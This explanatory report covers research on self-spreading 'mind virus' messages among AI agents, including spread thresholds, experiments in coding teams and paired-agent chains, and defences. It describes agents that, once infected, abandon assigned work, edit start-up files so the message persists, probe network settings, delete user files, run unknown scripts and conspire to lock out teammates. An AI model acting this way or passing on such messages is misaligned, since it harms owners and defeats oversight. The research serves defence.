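# Spread of Harmful Ideas and Behaviour Between AI Agents: How Serious the Risk Is and What Limits It

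## What does it mean to call the risk of spread between AI agents serious yet limited?

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. More and more of them work alongside other agents, exchanging messages and reading each other's files, so an idea, an instruction or a bad habit can pass from one agent to the next. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested one form of this spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other two belong to the company's fellowship programme. The paper concludes that mind viruses pose a "real but currently limited" risk, which may change quickly as networks of agents grow.

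How reassuring that is depends on what "real" and "limited" mean. Each word covers more than one claim, and the claims do not all rest on the same evidence.

### Agents, their memory and the ways they meet

An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how an agent usually works in a loop. The model writes a plan, the software turns part of that text into an action such as running a command or sending a message, and the model reads the result as new text before the loop repeats. A fixed pipeline of model calls, in which a programmer has set the order of steps, is not an agent by their definition, though it can suffer some of the same failures.

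A model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next step. According to Anthropic's engineers, this includes the system instructions, the tools, outside data and the message history. The system instructions, or system prompt, are the standing orders at the start. A message from another agent therefore becomes part of the same text as the owner's orders, and the model has to work out which to follow. The context is cleared when the session resets, and any idea that existed only there is lost.

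Memory files remove that limit. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude keep files in a directory outside the context and consult them in later sessions. An ordinary memory file like this matters only if the agent opens it and acts on what it finds. OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, also copies a file named SOUL.md, which holds the agent's persona and main instructions, into the system prompt, so the model sees it from the first step of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled one of their set-ups on OpenClaw and let the agents edit this file themselves. In such a system, something said in one conversation can become an instruction in every later session.

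The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. In a coding team, a few agents take jobs from a common queue and work on one codebase, so they can communicate through messages and through the files they leave behind. In other systems, a central agent called an orchestrator splits a job among specialised sub-agents and collects the results. The sub-agents communicate mostly with the orchestrator and seldom see the whole task. Open networks connect agents with different owners. Tens of thousands of agents interacted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, at its peak. Agents in runs that are meant to be separate can also come into contact through shared infrastructure, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 of the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

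### What counts as propagation

Propagation occurs when an idea, instruction or behaviour passes from agent to agent and those that adopt it become new sources. "Adopt" here describes conduct and does not imply belief. For example, in their coding experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the session.

Content can propagate between agents even if it doesn't include an instruction to spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered one model so that it treated a false statement as knowledge. The falsehood then spread through group chats and shared stores of information, because agents that had taken it up repeated it during their ordinary work.

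The failure most easily confused with propagation from outside is a single error passed down a pipeline. Reid and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for materials at a premium, and the production planner receives the same inflated forecast. The damage grows at each step, but the error has a single source and goes only where the pipeline would have sent the forecast anyway. Correcting the forecast and rerunning the pipeline fixes the later steps. In propagation, agents that have adopted the content keep passing it on even after the first agent is corrected.

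Gradual distortion is the same kind of problem as the pipeline error. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. However, the experimenters set the number of rewrites, and nothing in a distorted article made another rewrite more likely.

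Many agents can also fail in the same way without any contact. Suppose fifty firms use the same model to process invoices, and an unusual date format leads all fifty agents to pay late. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse: agents with similar underlying models share weaknesses. Using a mix of models would help, but cutting the links between the agents would not. Afterwards, this kind of failure can be hard to distinguish from propagation, because either can leave many agents doing the same odd thing. Only a record of the messages between agents will show which happened. The two can also occur together, because a message that influences one copy of a model has a good chance of influencing the others.

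Collusion and conflict differ from propagation because they describe how agents' aims relate to each other, not how something travels between agents. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, point to simulated markets in which independently aligned agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Each agent had its own reason to want high prices, and none had to persuade another. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome where agents with partly different goals miss a result that would have been better for some and worse for none, as when several agents exhaust a resource they all need. Propagation can still end in collusion. In the mind virus experiments, some infected agents discussed shutting out those that had not joined.

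### Where it sits among multi-agent risks

Writers on these risks often call them emergent. Hammond and colleagues use the word for behaviour that a system of interacting parts shows but none of the parts shows alone. Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent systemic risk as one that tests of single models cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, works through scenarios of this sort for electricity grids and social welfare. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, every agent in these scenarios can behave as designed, and the trouble comes from the feedback between them. Such scenarios show how these problems could happen but don't estimate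 how often they do.

Propagation meets these conditions only in part. A test on one agent can show quite well how readily it accepts a given message, and Bisconti and colleagues accordingly list "prompt infection", where one model treats an instruction in another's output as valid, among the risks that already appear between two to five agents. But such a test doesn't show how far the message would spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the same kinds of message in a team where the infected agent could contact every other agent and in one where it could contact only one, and adoption was much lower in the second team. The difference came from the topology, which is a property of the group. A message can spread this way without the group developing goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues treat the emergence of such collective goals as a separate and more speculative matter, and they knew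 of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts failures into three types according to the agents' objectives: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate but nobody wants them to. It also identifies seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

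Propagation belongs in the lower layer, mainly under network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections can produce large changes in the whole system. When somebody plants the content on purpose, it also falls under multi-agent security, and Hammond and colleagues compare such attacks with computer worms. Selection pressures contribute too, since versions of an idea that induce more copying tend to outlast the rest. Hammond and colleagues also classify correlated failure under network effects, because a model behind thousands of agents is in effect a hub to which all of them connect. That makes sense for a catalogue of hazards, but judging whether something is spreading requires distinguishing failures that pass between agents through contact from those that occur without it, because the remedies differ.

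The term "risk of propagation" describes how a problem could spread through a system, but not what the problem would be or how serious it would be.

### The claims inside the verdict

Reid and colleagues follow risk management in distinguishing a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which is the failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. Calling the spread between agents "real" is mostly a claim about the failure mode, and calling it "limited" is a claim about the risk, so it can be both. Calling it "serious" is a stronger claim than calling it "real", because it requires evidence that the spread would do great harm if it happened.

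The best supported part of the verdict is that spread is possible. One sound demonstration is enough to show this, and Papadopoulos and colleagues provide it for a small coding team and for a chain of agents that met in pairs. However, they started each trial by infecting one agent by hand with a message that a search procedure had optimized for its ability to spread. They therefore show that agents can pass on a message made to spread, but leave to future work whether ideas that nobody designed would also spread.

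Whether spread does harm, and how much, depends on the payload (whatever the message carries apart from its instruction to spread) and on what the infected agents can access. A coding agent that turns from its assigned work to whale conservation wastes its owner's time and money. An equally susceptible agent that runs payroll could do much more harm. The experiments took place in sandboxes, closed environments where little real damage was possible, so they measured what agents would attempt.

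The paper also claims that, at present, mind viruses seldom spread far or do much. Its summary calls the risk limited, and a passage near the end calls it a "minimal concern". It gives several reasons. A virus designed for a chosen purpose takes a lot of resources to make and may fail on other models. A harmful one has to overcome the same safety training that resists jailbreaks, which are messages that talk a model out of its rules. Simple countermeasures work. An attacker also usually has easier methods, because compromising one agent in a coding team already gives access to the machine, and anyone can flood an open network with posts.

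This last reason is weaker than it looks, because it only explains why an attacker would choose another method. A bad habit can also arise in one agent without an attacker and pass to its neighbours, whether or not there is an easier way to cause the same damage.

Finally, the verdict includes a forecast that the reasons for calm may not last. Companies may come to use specialised agents whose permissions can be reached only through several other agents, and a self-spreading message might then be the only way to reach them. In a large network where many agents carry the content, cleaning them one at a time could fail because those still infected would reinfect the others. The forecast has no date or probability attached, but it depends on whether agents' power to persuade other agents grows faster with capability than their power to resist persuasion.

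### Four senses of "limited"

The risk of spread can be limited because outbreaks are rare, stay small, have mild effects, or are easy to stop. The mind virus study provides some evidence on all four.

| Sense | What Papadopoulos and colleagues found | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Several attempts on Moltbook, but no evidence of very successful spread | How often it happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot look |
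| Small | Messages alone failed to spread through a simulated social network | How far they would get in tightly connected teams |
| Mild | In one test of a harmful ideology, agents went as far as probing the network in 1 of 20 trials | What agents with wider permissions and more time would do |
| Easily stopped | A short warning in the system prompt gave near-total immunity | How many operators add such a warning |

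None of these findings can substitute for another. Wide reach does not always mean great harm. In some of the study's long chains, agents kept passing the message on at much the same rate while its original ideology faded. The opposite case is more worrying, because an instruction that reaches only two agents may still cause a large loss if the second can approve payments. Harmful spread can also be rare but severe, and its rarity on Moltbook may partly reflect how little effort anyone had put into causing it.

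How easily the spread can be stopped depends most on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to governed systems, where a single organisation configures every agent and could add a warning to all of them in an afternoon. In an open network, each owner decides separately whether to add the warning, and agents without it remain as susceptible as before.

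## When does a message or behaviour spread through a population of agents, and when does it die out?

An idea spreads through a population of agents if each agent that adopts it passes it to more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. The same arithmetic applies fairly well to messages between agents, and researchers can use it to extrapolate from an experiment on a handful of agents to a network of thousands.

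### The reproduction number

Say an infected agent has k contacts with other agents while it carries the content, and each contact has a chance p of producing a new infection. Then:

R = kp

With four contacts and p = 0.5, R is 2. One infected agent infects two more, those two infect four, and the fifth hop adds 32. With a single contact, R is 0.5 and each generation is on average half the size of the one before. Spread therefore tends to grow when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues express this threshold as a number of contacts, writing that a mind virus tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others.

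A contact produces an infection only if the infected agent passes the content on and the other agent adopts it. Susceptibility refers only to the second step, so a message that persuades almost every agent that reads it can still die out if the agents that adopt it rarely pass it on.

For the spread to continue, p also has to stay high enough over many hops. If k is 3 and p stays at 0.5, R is 1.5 and the fifth hop adds between seven and eight infected agents on average. If p is 0.5 on the first hop but 0.25 on every later one, the fifth hop adds about half an agent on average, and the spread is dying out. A test that stops after one hop cannot distinguish these cases.

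*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a loss of this kind in simulated groups of personal assistants that never message each other but read documents written by other people's assistants. In one variant, the assistants had to carry the message from memory. Assistants that held the message left it out of 32 per cent of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65 per cent at the second and third hops, though the later figures are based on few documents.

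Papadopoulos and colleagues saw much less decay in their chain experiment, where agents lost their context between meetings. For messages that told agents to carry out a specific action, the infection rate fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The error bars understate the uncertainty in this result because they are calculated with the state of the previous hop held fixed. If the few agents infected at one hop happen to hold a garbled copy, every trial at the next hop starts from that copy.

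### A threshold of about two contacts

The chain experiment provides enough detail to work out p. About 88 per cent of infected agents carried the content in the file that the software copies into the system prompt, and they infected 55 per cent of the agents they met. The other 12 per cent kept it in ordinary files and infected 17 per cent. The average is:

p = (0.88 × 0.55) + (0.12 × 0.17) ≈ 0.50

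The threshold 1/p is therefore about two contacts. The average is correct only if the split between the two kinds of carrier stays the same from one generation to the next.

Infected agents, rather than the agents they met, accounted for most of the gap between 55 and 17 per cent. They failed to pass the content on in 23 per cent of meetings when it was in their system prompt, and in 68 per cent when it was in an ordinary file. Agents with the content in a file often failed because they overlooked the instruction when they were activated. If every infected agent had stored the content in an ordinary file, p would have been 0.17 and the threshold about six contacts.

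The threshold of two contacts was measured under conditions that favoured spread. Each contact was a whole session of conversation, usually with an agent that had nothing else to do. The messages came from a search for ones that spread well, and most of the trials used two fairly susceptible models. A busy agent that receives one message from a stranger would have a lower p. The hand-infected agents at the start of the chains infected 61 per cent of the agents they met, a higher rate than later agents achieved, so an assessor who tested only the first hop would have put the threshold at 1.6 contacts.

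### How many agents need to be immune

If a share v of the agents is immune, that share of contacts leads nowhere:

R = kp(1 − v)

Spread stops growing once v exceeds 1 − 1/(kp). With p = 0.5, this threshold is one third of the agents when each has three contacts and 80 per cent when each has ten. The threshold rises with the number of contacts because an agent that meets ten others can fail to infect most of them and still infect more than one.

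With the warning Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, v is roughly the share of agents that carry it. In an open network where each agent has ten contacts, four out of five agents would need to carry it.

The formula also assumes that the immune agents are scattered at random. Suppose 80 per cent of a network is immune, but the other 20 per cent belong to a few careless owners and deal mostly with each other. Among those 20 per cent, v is close to zero and R is close to 5.

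### Outbreaks below the threshold and failures above it

An R below 1 means that each outbreak ends by itself. It doesn't mean that outbreaks are small. One seed infects R agents on average, those infect R² more, and so on. Counting the seed, the total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, used this formula to compare animal diseases that reach humans. A poorly adapted disease with R = 0.1 causes an average of 1.1 cases per introduction, one with R = 0.5 causes two, and an almost adapted one with R = 0.9 causes ten. Close to the threshold, small changes in R have large effects. For example, an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected outbreak from ten cases to twenty.

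Outbreak sizes vary widely around these averages. If each infected agent has two contacts and p is 0.45, R is 0.9, yet 30 per cent of seeds infect nobody. The average size reaches ten because a few outbreaks are much larger. Someone who looks at only a handful of seeds will probably see mostly very small outbreaks and may underestimate R.

Above the threshold, growth is not certain, because the first few infected agents, or seeds, may all fail to pass the content on. In the model that Arinaminpathy and McLean use, the spread from n seeds dies out with probability 1/Rⁿ. At R = 1.5, spread from a single seed dies out two times in three. In that model, some cases last much longer than others and so infect many more. If every agent instead has exactly three contacts and a 50 per cent chance of passing the content to each, R is still 1.5, but spread from a single seed dies out only 24 per cent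 of the time. Uneven transmission makes early extinction more likely, and the outbreaks that survive depend on a few agents that each infect many others.

Transmission between agents can be very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* included 12 larger simulations with 30 assistants each. About 53 per cent of the infected assistants infected no others, while the 20 per cent that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Part of this unevenness arose because some assistants were infected too late to infect others. But even among those infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended, 43 per cent infected no others.

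The formula for outbreak size can also be used to estimate R. If R is below 1 and finished outbreaks average four agents, R is about 0.75. But a single large outbreak can change the average a lot. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* therefore calculates the probability of every outbreak size, allowing for uneven transmission, so that an investigator can use the sizes of all recorded outbreaks instead of only their average. A company that logs which agents repeated an odd instruction could use the same method.

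### Seeds

The total number of infected agents also depends on how often spread starts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes rogue behaviour among agents as an epidemic that can start without an attacker, when an agent deviates from a legitimate task. If this happens once in 100,000 sessions, a million sessions produce about ten such deviations, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent.

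| R | Infected agents per seed | Infected agents from ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 200 |

Below the threshold, halving the seed rate halves the total, and so does lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8. Above the threshold, keeping seeds rare protects much less, because a single seed that takes hold can spread widely. At R = 1.5, the chance that all ten seeds die out is under 2 per cent by Arinaminpathy and McLean's formula. Wu and colleagues point out that training agents to deviate less often does not by itself lower R. An agent that almost never starts a prohibited shortcut may still follow one that another agent passes to it.

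The rate of one in 100,000 is an illustrative assumption. Wu and colleagues say their experiments do not establish how often such deviations arise naturally. They also note that seeds may cluster, because many sessions share a prompt or a model version. There could be no seeds for months, then hundreds in an afternoon after a faulty update, with the same long-run average.

### What it means to have seen no cases

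Tests for rare events usually find no cases, even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, so zero cases in n trials gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30. Smaller samples need the exact formula. Wu and colleagues use it to show that 20 runs with no cases still leave an upper bound of 13.9 per cent.

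Bringing the upper bound down to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean sessions. Even then, a company that ran a million more sessions could not rule out ten seeds among them.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that every case is detected. Three hundred thousand repetitions of one task are good evidence only about that task. If monitoring catches only half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. "No cases" also has to refer to a definite event. A record of 300,000 sessions without an outbreak puts an upper bound on the outbreak rate per session, but it doesn't show whether seeds are rare or whether they are common and R is low. A network with common seeds and low R is in more danger if its agents start to communicate more.

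### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula R = kp assumes that agents are identical and meet at random, that each contact is an independent chance of transmission, that the content does not change as it spreads, and that agents do not recover. Real systems break all of these assumptions, which leads the formula to overestimate spread in some ways and underestimate it in others.

Assuming random mixing can make R look too low when some agents have far more contacts than others. In a network where nine in ten agents have two contacts and the rest have twelve, the average is three. With p = 0.25, the formula gives R = 0.75, which means the content should die out. But content travels along contacts, and a contact is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent. An agent reached this way has six contacts on average. One of those infected it, so it can infect the other five. R is therefore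 1.25, and the content keeps spreading.

In theory, the threshold can shrink towards zero in very large networks with enough highly connected nodes, so that almost any p sustains an epidemic. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) argues that this holds for a wide range of uneven networks if a node can catch the infection again after recovering. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that when recovered nodes stay immune, the threshold vanishes only where contacts are most unequally distributed. Agents fit the first case better, since an agent that is reset and given no warning is as susceptible as before. However, these results apply to networks of unlimited size, and *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* points out that a finite network always keeps an effective threshold, although it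 can be very low in a large one.

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* offer some support for this, since the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. But in the smaller groups, of 3 to 12 assistants, no measure of network structure predicted how far the message spread. Network theory is probably a better guide to large networks than to small teams.

In a small population, assuming random mixing has the opposite effect and overestimates the eventual size of the outbreak. Infected agents soon start meeting others that already have the content, and these contacts cause no new infections. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* shows this with simulated populations of 50 people, in which outbreaks with an R of 1.5 and 2.5 both ended for lack of new people to infect. The same happened among the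 30 assistants. Those infected in the first 15 steps infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, while those infected in the next 15 steps infected between 0.4 and 0.9. These estimates are rough, because each early figure is based on only 19 to 30 infections and one assistant that infected 19 others greatly raised the highest figure. Assistants infected later also had less time to infect others.

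When agents differ in susceptibility, an estimate of R can be too low or too high. Suppose half the agents are immune, the other half adopt the content 80 per cent of the time, and each agent has two contacts. R is 0.8 if they all mix at random, but 1.6 if the susceptible half only meet each other. Content tuned to one model also often fails on another, so an R measured among copies of one susceptible model will be too high for a network of many models. The standard solution, which Wu and colleagues adopt, is a table called a next-generation matrix. Each entry gives the number of agents of one type that an infected agent of another type infects. R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which infections grow per generation once the mix of types has settled.

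*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks each entry down into a product of the contact rate, the time an infected agent stays active, and the chances that the content arrives, works and persists. Its worked values are only illustrative, and the paper lists reasons why real fleets of agents violate its assumptions, including shared infrastructure, linked credentials and defenders who adapt.

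Contacts between agents are seldom independent either. Copies of one model tend to accept or refuse the same message together, so using an average p underestimates the expected outbreak. If a message has R = 0.9 in half of all fleets and R = 0.1 in the rest, using the average R of 0.5 gives an estimate of two infected agents per seed. The true average is 5.6, nearly all of it from the susceptible fleets. Repeated contacts between the same two agents can cause the opposite error. An agent that has refused a message once may keep refusing it, so counting each repeat as a new chance can overestimate spread. One assistant in the 30-agent simulations read six infected documents and never adopted the message. Repetition could also make an agent more likely to accept a message, in which case the estimate would be too low.

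Content can lose its ability to spread as agents reword it, which makes an early measurement of p too high. But selection favours versions that spread better, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence of such adaptation in their longer runs. Adaptation is hard to predict, and no number of failed introductions can prove that it will never happen. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a disease that needed several mutations before it could spread well, with almost no benefit from having only some of them. In one simulation it reached humans 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16 per cent of these outbreaks exceeded two cases. If each mutation had helped the disease spread somewhat better, larger outbreaks would have given a warning.

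Recovery reduces the number of contacts an infected agent has before it returns to its proper task. If an infected agent has two contacts a day and nobody notices it for three days, k is 6. If a monitor resets it after half a day, k is 1, and with p = 0.5 R falls from 3 to 0.5. Ignoring recovery therefore overestimates R, and the assumed recovery rate can determine the whole result. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, projected an R of 21 to 32 for a network in which every agent has five active contacts per cycle and operators clean up 5 per cent of infections per cycle. If they cleaned up half, the same formula would give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4. The share of agents infected at any time would settle at roughly 36 to 58 per cent instead of over 95 per cent, but neither clean-up rate comes from observation.

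Resetting agents also helps less when the content survives outside them. In one of the 30-agent simulations, a single document written at step 5 kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. Such an outbreak would appear to be over in a model that counts only infected agents, even though the document was still circulating.

Even a perfect estimate of R would show only how far a message spreads, not how much harm it does. A message with R = 0.95 reaches about 20 agents per seed, so if it wastes $10 of computing per agent, it costs about $200. A message with R = 0.5 reaches only about two, but if it makes each approve a false payment of $50,000, it costs about $100,000. R measured with a harmless message may also overstate how well a harmful one spreads. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* repeated its tests with harmful goals, such as weakening a security control, the share of runs in which the message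 reached a second hop fell from 57 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 93 to 89 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

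## How far do messages built to spread themselves get in experiments?

A message bred to spread can pass through many agents if they meet in pairs and have little else to do. In the longest chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, all four messages were still infecting new agents at the twentieth hop. But in a team of coding agents, messages bred to spread a belief seldom got past the agents the first carrier could contact directly. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers bred the messages, so the two results should be read together.

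### A team of six coding agents

In the first experiment, six agents shared a software project. They took jobs from a queue, worked in the same sandbox and could send each other private messages. One had a different system prompt, which gave it a belief and told it to spread that belief. Its only tool was messaging, so at first the belief could spread only through its messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

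The researchers judged infection from the agents' memory files. Near the end, they warned each of the other agents that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write down what was important to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but both methods gave noisier results.

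A score of 3 was hard to reach. For whale welfare, an agent that retold a story about whales and passed it on scored only 1. To score 3, it had to, for example, propose its own action to help whales or build a tool for them. The score therefore measures adoption better than transmission, because an agent that only relayed the message helped it spread without counting as infected. The standard also varied between beliefs, so small differences in their infection rates mean little. Agents with the Chinese or American version of national supremacy had to argue that the country should lead the world, while those with the German version had to promote authoritarian order and discipline.

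Two of the four kinds of belief were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

Because it is hard to guess what will make a message spread, the researchers developed their messages by trial and selection. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variants of a message, and the researchers tested how well each one spread in a few short trials. The model then revised the variants using the scores, usually for nine generations. This method can succeed without anyone understanding why a variant works. The researchers chose an open model because Claude models refused to write the variants.

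The benign beliefs spread in more models than the harmful ones. When every agent could contact every other, the AI-supremacy message spread through teams of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B agents, but not teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The AI-welfare message spread in all six models except DeepSeek, whose agents did not write it into memory. The researchers attribute that failure mainly to a lack of capability, so it probably isn't evidence of resistance to the idea.

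The researchers bred the harmful messages only on Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the failures on other models may have come from the messages being tuned to Gemini and not from their harmful content. The content does seem to matter for Haiku, at least, because the researchers first tried to breed harmful messages directly on it and every attempt failed.

The message spread much less when a second agent had to pass it on. In the other version of the team, the first agent could contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest. The message usually stopped at this go-between, although it reached the rest of the team in some trials. The go-between had a coding job to do and saw the belief only in messages it received, whereas the first agent had the belief in its system prompt and no task except spreading it.

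The way the messages were bred probably made the drop larger. All the breeding took place in the fully connected team, where a variant could score well through the first agent's messages alone, so there was little selection for messages that a second agent would pass on. The result shows that these messages spread poorly at the second hop, but messages bred to spread through an intermediate agent might do better.

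### What the infected agents did

The infected agents mostly stopped doing their assigned work. In one trial with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had adopted the whale message wrote code to translate whale calls and took detailed notes on the timing of the clicks. They planned to write to whale researchers but had no access to email.

Gemini 3 Flash agents with the AI-supremacy message went further. They wrote manifestos, created scripts to help the message spread, and changed a start-up file so that the message would survive a restart. Much more rarely, they took actions that could have led to real damage. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent examined the machine's network settings and sent a request to an internal service of the cloud provider, but this caused no real harm. With only 20 trials, the true rate could be between about 0.1 and 25 per cent.

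The agents' own notes are weaker evidence of what they did. In one memory file, an agent wrote that the group's traffic was disguised as routine system activity. But the file was written in the style of science fiction, and some of what it described may have been role-play.

Agents often talked about acting against other agents with both kinds of harmful message. In one trial, an agent declared a teammate hostile and asked others to help lock it out of the code. In another, an agent ordered others to isolate a teammate that had not replied and to ignore its messages unless it gave in. Some of these exchanges were between agents that had both started out clean, so the first agent did not have to be there to direct the hostility.

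### A chain of agents that meet in pairs

The second experiment was a simplified model of a large, loosely connected network. Each agent had its own sandbox, an empty memory file and the standard OpenClaw persona file, SOUL.md. Agents met in pairs and could exchange messages over ten turns each. The software then erased their contexts, so an infected agent carried only its files into its next meeting. In most of the chain tests, a new agent counted as infected if its files contained the message's content and would probably lead it to pass the message on when it next ran.

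The researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop, often at 20, because a successful message would soon have infected too many agents for them to simulate every meeting. They divided these meetings among the agents infected at the previous hop, so with 20 meetings, two infected agents would each meet ten new agents. The chain ended when a hop produced no new infections. The share of new agents infected at each hop is an estimate of p, the chance of infection per contact. Because the number of meetings was fixed, the experiment never contained a growing outbreak, and any claim about exponential growth is extrapolated from p.

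Messages bred in the coding team did badly here. Those promoting AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale messages lasted only a few hops. The messages promoting AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted all ten hops, but the agents carrying them showed little of the original belief.

To measure the belief separately from its spread, the researchers asked infected agents indirect questions. In one, they said they were about to shut down an outdated fleet of AI agents and asked for tips. One agent infected with the AI welfare belief replied that it was the wrong mind to ask, because it had just read files about minds treating each other as having inherent worth. A judge model scored such answers from 0 to 2.

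Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred new messages in the chain, over two hops, and selected for both spread and belief. Some of these messages kept the belief mostly intact for ten hops. Many others did well over two hops but lost the belief in longer chains, so two-hop results were a poor predictor of performance in longer chains. The researchers saw no harmful ideology spread between Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

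### How the content drifts

Agents often changed a message's content when they put it into their own words. One message began as a claim that AI agents owed their existence to American civilisation. After agents had passed it on several times, the claim about America was gone, and they were telling each other that they depended on the Linux computers they ran on, which was true and harmless.

The AI-supremacy message drifted in a similar way. In an early version, the claim was that machines were better than humans at deciding how to reach a goal. By a late hop, the infected agent said it was idle until humans gave it something to do, and offered to write some monitoring scripts. In the AI-welfare chain, agents lost the position on AI rights and passed on only the idea that each mind should treat the next as real.

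There were two main causes. First, new agents already had a persona file telling them to be helpful, and they often merged the message into that file instead of replacing it. Second, each agent shortened and reworded the message it received, which tended to favour versions that agents found more acceptable.

Drift didn't necessarily slow the spread. An attacker who wanted agents to promote a particular country would have failed, but the agents would still have spent time on something neither their owners nor the attacker had asked for.

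The messages that drifted least were those that agents copied word for word. The breeding process on its own produced messages with instructions to copy at least part of their text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash agents often agreed to replace their persona file with the copied text. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents were more reluctant to do so, so the messages that succeeded with that model survived in separate files.

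### Messages that carry an action

Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred messages meant to make agents take a single harmful action. The four that succeeded led agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, alter a programming tool so that it secretly marked saved work, delete files from a user's home directory, or download and run a script from an unknown source. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Most agents copied the text exactly, which helps explain why the infection rate stayed fairly steady as the messages passed from one agent to the next.

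These rates describe the best messages the search could find, and an average candidate would have done much worse. The researchers counted a search as successful only if it produced a message that survived five hops, and every message they studied in the chain had passed that test.

A fifth payload, for leaking secrets, failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 after several attempts, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The main search had also failed to produce a file-deleting message that worked on Haiku, but a coding agent that read the transcripts and revised the message found one that spread. The secret-leaking failure may therefore be due as much to the search method as to Haiku's resistance.

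Some agents inspected the download script before running it and did not carry out the action exactly as specified. They still counted as infected because their files would lead them to pass the message on, so the infection rate for this payload is higher than the rate at which agents performed the action.

In the 20-hop chains, the researchers looked for signs that the messages were evolving. Between hops, they erased every file except the persona file, so only that file could carry the message. The file-deleting message and the one that altered the programming tool barely changed, because new versions died out. The other two accumulated changes, with softer commands in some surviving versions and an added list of the agents that had carried the message in others.

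The researchers then tested surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, and some infected more agents than the original had. This suggests that selection can make a message spread better without anyone designing the change. But the evidence is thin, because each message went through only one long chain, with about 20 meetings per hop, and when several versions are tested, one may come out ahead partly by luck.

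### The "viral persona"

Many of the successful messages, and the agents they infected, used the same strange language. They described agents as nodes in a network, referred to resonance and echoes, and expressed worries about memory and consciousness. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona". It appeared both in messages about whales and in messages about national supremacy.

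The style came mostly from the model that wrote the messages. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.5 for new messages without breeding them, the themes were about as common as in the bred ones. Resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the unbred messages and 22 per cent of the bred ones. If the themes had been essential to spreading, selection should have made them more common. Other models also used them when asked to write such messages, though Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

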